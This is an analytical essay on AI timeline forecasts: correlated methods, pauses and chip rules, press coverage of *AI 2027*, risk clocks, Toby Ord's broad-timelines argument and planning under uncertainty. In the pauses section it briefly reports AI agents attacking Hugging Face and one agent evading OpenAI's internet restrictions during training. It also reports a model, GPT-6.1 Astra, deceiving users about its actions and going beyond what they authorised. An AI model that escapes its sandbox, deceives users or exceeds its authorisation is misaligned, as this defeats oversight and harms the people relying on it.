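A forecaster can also try to reduce error by using several methods. In August 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that three ways of extrapolating to Automated Coder, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. He also saw "interesting convergence" with a fourth method, which stretches the remaining dates in *AI 2027* to fit the pace of events so far and gives a date between mid-2027 and early 2028.

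Combining several methods should add less confidence if they could be wrong for the same reason. If three methods are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are unrelated, their average is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.9, hardly better than one method alone.

Each of Kokotajlo's three methods estimates only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. All three then use the same simulation to calculate when a company will have that much, with compute and staff forecasts that, as Halstead noted, the group had not updated since December. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. A single strong coding model raises the time horizon, the uplift and the revenue together, so an unusually good year would bias them all in the same direction. The fourth method compares events with a scenario that Kokotajlo helped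 to write.

In a footnote, Lifland and colleagues accept that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland made one exception and checked the simple uplift model's results before settling his inputs for it.

Although the methods agreed, a mistake in the part they shared could still make the forecast wrong. Within three months, METR published an estimate of Anthropic's speed that was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's distribution. The November forecast uses more methods, and most of them point to 2027, but several rely on evidence about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the current speedup from METR's work on the company and the trend in automated tasks from a graph the company had published. If Anthropic's year was unusual, those methods will all be wrong.

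A method with a different weakness would be a more useful check. Estimates based on the brain don't depend on coding data or on Anthropic, but their range is too wide to confirm or refute any particular year.

### Pauses, limits and chip rules

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and early autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stop, which followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI blocked its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

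In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Late that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as new problems appeared, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*. Around the same time it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, urged Anthropic to respond by holding back its own next large models. But OpenAI planned to keep training from the same base model, so the cancellation delayed research less than it delayed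 the product.

A pause of a few weeks hardly matters when the forecast has a range of several years. Lasting changes to the rate of growth matter far more. The next table shows their effect on a milestone four powers of ten away, which would take 3.5 years to reach at 1.15 powers of ten a year. It assumes that the changes affect every leading company equally.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| All work stops for a month | 1 month |
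| Safety monitoring adds 20% to the cost of all computing, permanently | Under 1 month |
| Companies lose half their computing power once, then grow as before | 3 months |
| Yearly growth, in powers of ten, falls by a quarter | 14 months |
| Yearly growth, in powers of ten, halves | 3.5 years |

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, so the second row overstates the burden. The third row probably understates the delay, because losing chips would also limit experiments and slow progress on algorithms.

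The assumption that everyone slows down is the weak point. The fastest company determines when the world reaches a milestone, so a pause at one company changes that date only if that company was ahead or its competitors pause too. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes this problem.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a broader slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety (Financial Express, 2026, *‘We must slow the pace’*). Altman and Musk said they agreed. The plan has three steps (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees.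 Companies in democracies would then coordinate, and finally the rest of the world would join, perhaps with a "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development by itself.

The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thinks people who expect to control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves", according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow its own work, but not that competitors will slow down together.

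Companies could also agree to limit how capable their models may become, but they would need a good way to measure capability. Pretraining loss would be a poor measure because capability can rise a great deal while loss stays the same, as Jared Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models showed. A limit that companies can satisfy while their models keep improving would delay milestones very little. If a limit held until companies had shown adequate safeguards, the date would depend mostly on how quickly they finished the safety work.

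The American chip rule of 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Since American companies are ahead, the rule probably won't change when the first Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. It could still affect that date indirectly, because a larger lead over China would give American companies more room to slow down.

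The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and disclose everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Semafor's *View* reports that the plan includes a pause of a couple of years, and compares its politics to a fairy tale. In September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to exchange information on the dangers of AI, but he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not slow down, because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

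The year in the title *AI 2040* is when Kokotajlo and his colleagues think superintelligence should arrive. They propose the delay because they expect superintelligence much sooner otherwise. Despite the titles, the group did not move its forecast by 13 years between *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In August, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was November 2027.

### Forecasts that leave out the slowdown

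Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its authors assumed they did not. Lifland and colleagues then decided to forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause. The November forecast uses a looser condition and assumes only that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place.

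There are good reasons to forecast without a slowdown. A simulation of research has no information for predicting a treaty. A government can also use such a forecast to see how much time it has if it does nothing, and the group can use the same model to estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay AI.

But readers usually want to know when AI will arrive, so they have to account for the chance of a slowdown themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. If the two are unrelated, the overall chance is 35%.

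Fast progress probably makes a slowdown more likely. OpenAI paused because its models had become dangerously good at breaking into computers, and Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI had begun to improve itself. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% when progress is fast enough to reach the milestone in 2027 and 10% when it isn't, the average is still 30%, but the overall chance of reaching the milestone falls to 25%.

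A forecast can help to bring about a slowdown or a race. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, and the AI Futures Project used its November dates to argue for an immediate pause. A government that believes those dates might negotiate, or it might conclude that its rival is a year from superintelligence and relax the rules for its own companies, which would bring the milestone closer. Trump refused to slow AI development even though Vance had read *AI 2027*, but there is little evidence so far about which effect is larger.

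This makes the forecasts harder to grade. If the companies agree to a long slowdown in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears that year, the November forecast will not have been tested, because it applies only if there is no such slowdown. The forecasters could partly avoid this problem by also publishing how likely they think a slowdown is and how long they expect it to last.

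## How forecasts turn into countdowns in public

Most people see only a year in a headline, without the forecast's range or conditions. Sometimes the forecasters put the year there themselves. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case, because its authors later published what they had believed at each stage.

### How newspapers read AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when his team began drafting the AI 2027 scenario in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and some of his colleagues' were in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander told readers this at the launch, in an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be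 annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would go more slowly in about four cases out of five.

AI 2027 had the year in its title and described its story in the introduction as the authors' "best guess". Kokotajlo and colleagues waited more than seven months before adding a note there explaining that their median forecasts were later.

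In December 2025 the team published its new model, and in January newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the same article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Other outlets picked up the story, including Croatia's tportal in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?") and the trade publication eWeek in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). The business magazine Inc. went furthest, claiming in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

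The team identified three errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with the new model's result when every setting was at its median, although these are different kinds of estimates. Several also attributed dates from the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the site then used Eli Lifland's settings by default. The next table compares the newspapers' dates with the two men's medians for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

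| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper dates for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The Guardian mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that his team's timelines had been longer than that. The Independent reported a delay of about three years, but the same sentence gave a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, seven years later than the 2027 date in its own article. It also presented a post by Kokotajlo as his explanation of the December model, although he wrote the post in November. The authors accept part of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new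 most likely year very prominently.

The team had mostly been correcting its model, but a reader could easily have concluded from the word "delay" that AI had slowed down.

### The return of 2027

Ten months later, Lifland and colleagues produced a countdown themselves. The title of their November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", gives no probability or condition. Only people who read the text would learn that they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown and gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

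Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo saying much the same as the title and adding, "I am scared, sad, and angry." But it also said that even people in his field mostly expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. It mentioned the redactions in METR's report and described new OpenAI research that used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress. The article was much fairer to the forecast than the January articles were, although a magazine has more room for such details than a headline.

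In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the military news site Defense One that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline is accurate but not very informative, because someone who gives 2027 a 5% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both agree with it.

### Clocks and countdowns

Several organisations display the danger from AI as a clock approaching midnight. They borrowed the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced in 1947 to warn about nuclear war. The *Bulletin*'s science and security board resets it every year. According to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), the board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. AI is one of several threats the board considers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics.

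IMD, a Swiss business school, runs a clock for AI alone. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled" AGI, acting without human oversight, could do significant harm. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, software collects material from over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and staff combine it with expert opinion. They consider how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how much it can do in the physical world, and how well governments and companies regulate it. IMD describes these inputs but gives no formula for converting them into minutes, or minutes into a date. It says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares such predictions to betting on a lottery that may have no tickets.

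The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later IMD (2025) moved it to 20 minutes, and in March 2026 IMD (2026) moved it to 18. IMD never said that a minute stands for a fixed amount of time or progress, so extending the trend to midnight gives meaningless dates. The clock would reach midnight in March 2028 at the first year's pace, in about August 2028 at the average pace since the launch, and in September 2030 at the pace of the latest six months.

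| Display | Who sets it | Based on | Link to a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | The *Bulletin*'s science and security board | The board's yearly judgement of several global threats | None |
| AI Safety Clock | IMD | News monitoring and expert judgement | None given |
| AI Doomsday Clock | The website INHUMAIN.AI | The site's own scores for eight kinds of risk | None given |
| Alan's conservative countdown to AGI | One AI commentator | His judgement of progress, as a percentage | None, unless the remaining points take a known time |
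| Clock posted on LessWrong | A forum user | A forecast on Metaculus | Direct |

In February 2026, *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) stood at eight minutes to midnight and IMD's clock at 20. Each organisation has its own definition of midnight and its own scale, so the difference doesn't mean that they disagreed about when anything would happen.

The clock on LessWrong does have a rule. It counts down to a date from Metaculus, so it is only as steady as that forecast. In February 2025, a clock set to the median of the main Metaculus question would have shown about five years and two months. By late October, eight months later, it would have shown seven years and eight months, an increase of two and a half years.

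The people who run a risk clock can also turn it back if they think the danger has fallen. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses this idea in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), which argues for international cooperation to control the pace of AI. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July urging the US government to support such cooperation. Tang uses the clock to represent a danger that people can reduce, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

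### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a span of a few years must think it very unlikely that equally capable colleagues are right. His second is that forecasters known for early or late dates often have wide distributions themselves.

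Kokotajlo was his main example. At that time Kokotajlo's most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided this distribution by American presidential terms:

| Term ends in | Chance that the AI arrives during the term |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% |
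| January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord thinks people who hear "four years" take it to mean between three and five. Three to five years from March 2026 falls entirely within the next presidential term, to which Kokotajlo gave 35%. By Kokotajlo's estimate, then, someone who understood his median this way had at least a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. That milestone may come later than Kokotajlo's, so their disagreement may be smaller than the eight-year gap between their medians.

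In an interview that July, Ord listed 14 common mistakes about timelines. Several match what happened to *AI 2027*: people remember the single date and discard the error bars, use the same word for very different milestones, and forecast what "could" happen when they need to know what will. He also warned against dismissing experts who disagree, and against assuming that the test AI is currently passing is the last one it needs to pass.

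The argument from disagreement is weaker when some of the experts know more than others. Part of the disagreement in early 2026 was about how fast AI companies were already moving, which METR could at least roughly measure by going inside one. Its report didn't settle this, and Ege Erdil still expected much later dates than Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo's March distribution gave his milestone between a 10% and a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November, his team gave it a 35% to 65% chance, which is a big change for eight months. This change doesn't count much against Ord, because 2027 was already inside the range he wanted people to plan for. Ord also doubted that the acceleration was as large as METR estimated.

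Forecasters still disagree about the near term, and even a very wide distribution can give too little probability to the next two years. Ord's interval left only about a 10% chance of transformative AI before March 2029, though he said in July that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. Mowshowitz wrote in November that anyone who doesn't give superintelligence in 2027 an "importantly non-zero chance" is making a clear mistake.

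### Why name a year at all

*AI 2027* is deliberately specific because most claims about the future are, in its words, "frustratingly vague". It argues that writing out a whole story exposes questions a general forecast would miss and lets critics check later who was right.

Kokotajlo had some evidence for this. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026, in which he correctly predicted models that reason in writing, limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But he expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted hadn't appeared by early 2025, when Alexander reviewed the story.

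Readers have tested *AI 2027* in the same way. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The one-month delay matters because the scenario was only five months old in August, so taking six months meant that events were moving at about 83% of the predicted speed. At that rate, an event due at the end of 2027 would slip to the middle of 2028. A forecast of "transformative AI within a few decades" would be too vague for this calculation.

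Such checks need more than a year. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, the author expected that Anthropic's prediction would be clearly false by mid-2027. But Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought the prediction was, though some of its statements suggested more than 50%. Without a stated probability, one miss can't show how badly calibrated the company was.

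Naming a year also invites criticism if the year passes quietly. Ord says most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects this to happen in 2027 to people associated with the scenario, including many who never endorsed the date. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) labels each dated forecast either "falsified" or "open". It counts as falsified the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, although someone who calls an event only slightly more likely than not expects to be wrong almost half the time.

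A wide range can mislead people in the opposite direction, because it may not prompt them to act as a single date would. Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts don't know when AI will arrive will pick the most convenient credible date, usually a late one. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes that it won't.

On balance, it seems worth naming years for the steps toward superintelligence, because critics can't check a lone date for superintelligence until that date arrives. *AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 and 2026, which critics could check while there was still time to change course.

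### Planning without a date

One way to plan is to hedge by preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready then. Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people who work on AI safety may hedge too much and neglect projects that take years, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

If a slow project is worth nothing when transformative AI arrives before it pays off, it has to promise more good than an immediate project to be worth choosing. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. It is worth writing if it would do at least 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) as much good as something immediate, provided it pays off in time. The required multiple is higher with Kokotajlo's March distribution.

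| Project pays off in | Chance that the AI arrives first | How many times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 1.4 |
| January 2033 | 63% | 2.7 |
| January 2037 | 76% | 4.2 |

Projects often differ in value by more than this, so even someone with Kokotajlo's views in March could reasonably have started a PhD. The calculation leaves out the advantage of doing immediate work while few others are doing it. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they account for timelines.

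Mowshowitz is stricter about plans for the whole problem. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. In Ord's volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within the year, but it should also start the slower work of building earthworks to divert the lava.

Ord wants governments and the safety community as a whole to cover every plausible period, while individuals work on whatever they do best. He also thinks plans for later dates should depend less on present conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, and different companies or countries may lead in AI.

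A government or company can also commit to act when AI reaches a measured level of capability, so the obligation arrives sooner if progress is faster than expected. The weakness is that companies usually set the level, do the measuring and decide what counts. The Business Times opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set such thresholds and then moved them as competition grew. A related problem is that Anthropic's estimate was too uncertain to show whether it had crossed its threshold for faster AI research.

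Outside evaluators could measure AI's abilities, but the trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If a safeguard takes six months to build and a dangerous ability doubles every four months, the ability will grow 2.8-fold during the work. The trigger therefore needs to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. Whoever sets it still needs to forecast how fast AI will improve, but not the year it will become dangerous.

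Journalists can report dates without turning them into countdowns if they include the milestone, the median, the interval, the condition and when the forecaster made the estimate. The last of these matters because Kokotajlo, for one, changed his forecasts three times in 2026. His August forecast for Automated Coder fits in a sentence:

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, assuming AI development went as fast as technically feasible. He gave a 50% chance that this would happen by November 2027 and an 80% chance that it would happen between January 2027 and April 2030.
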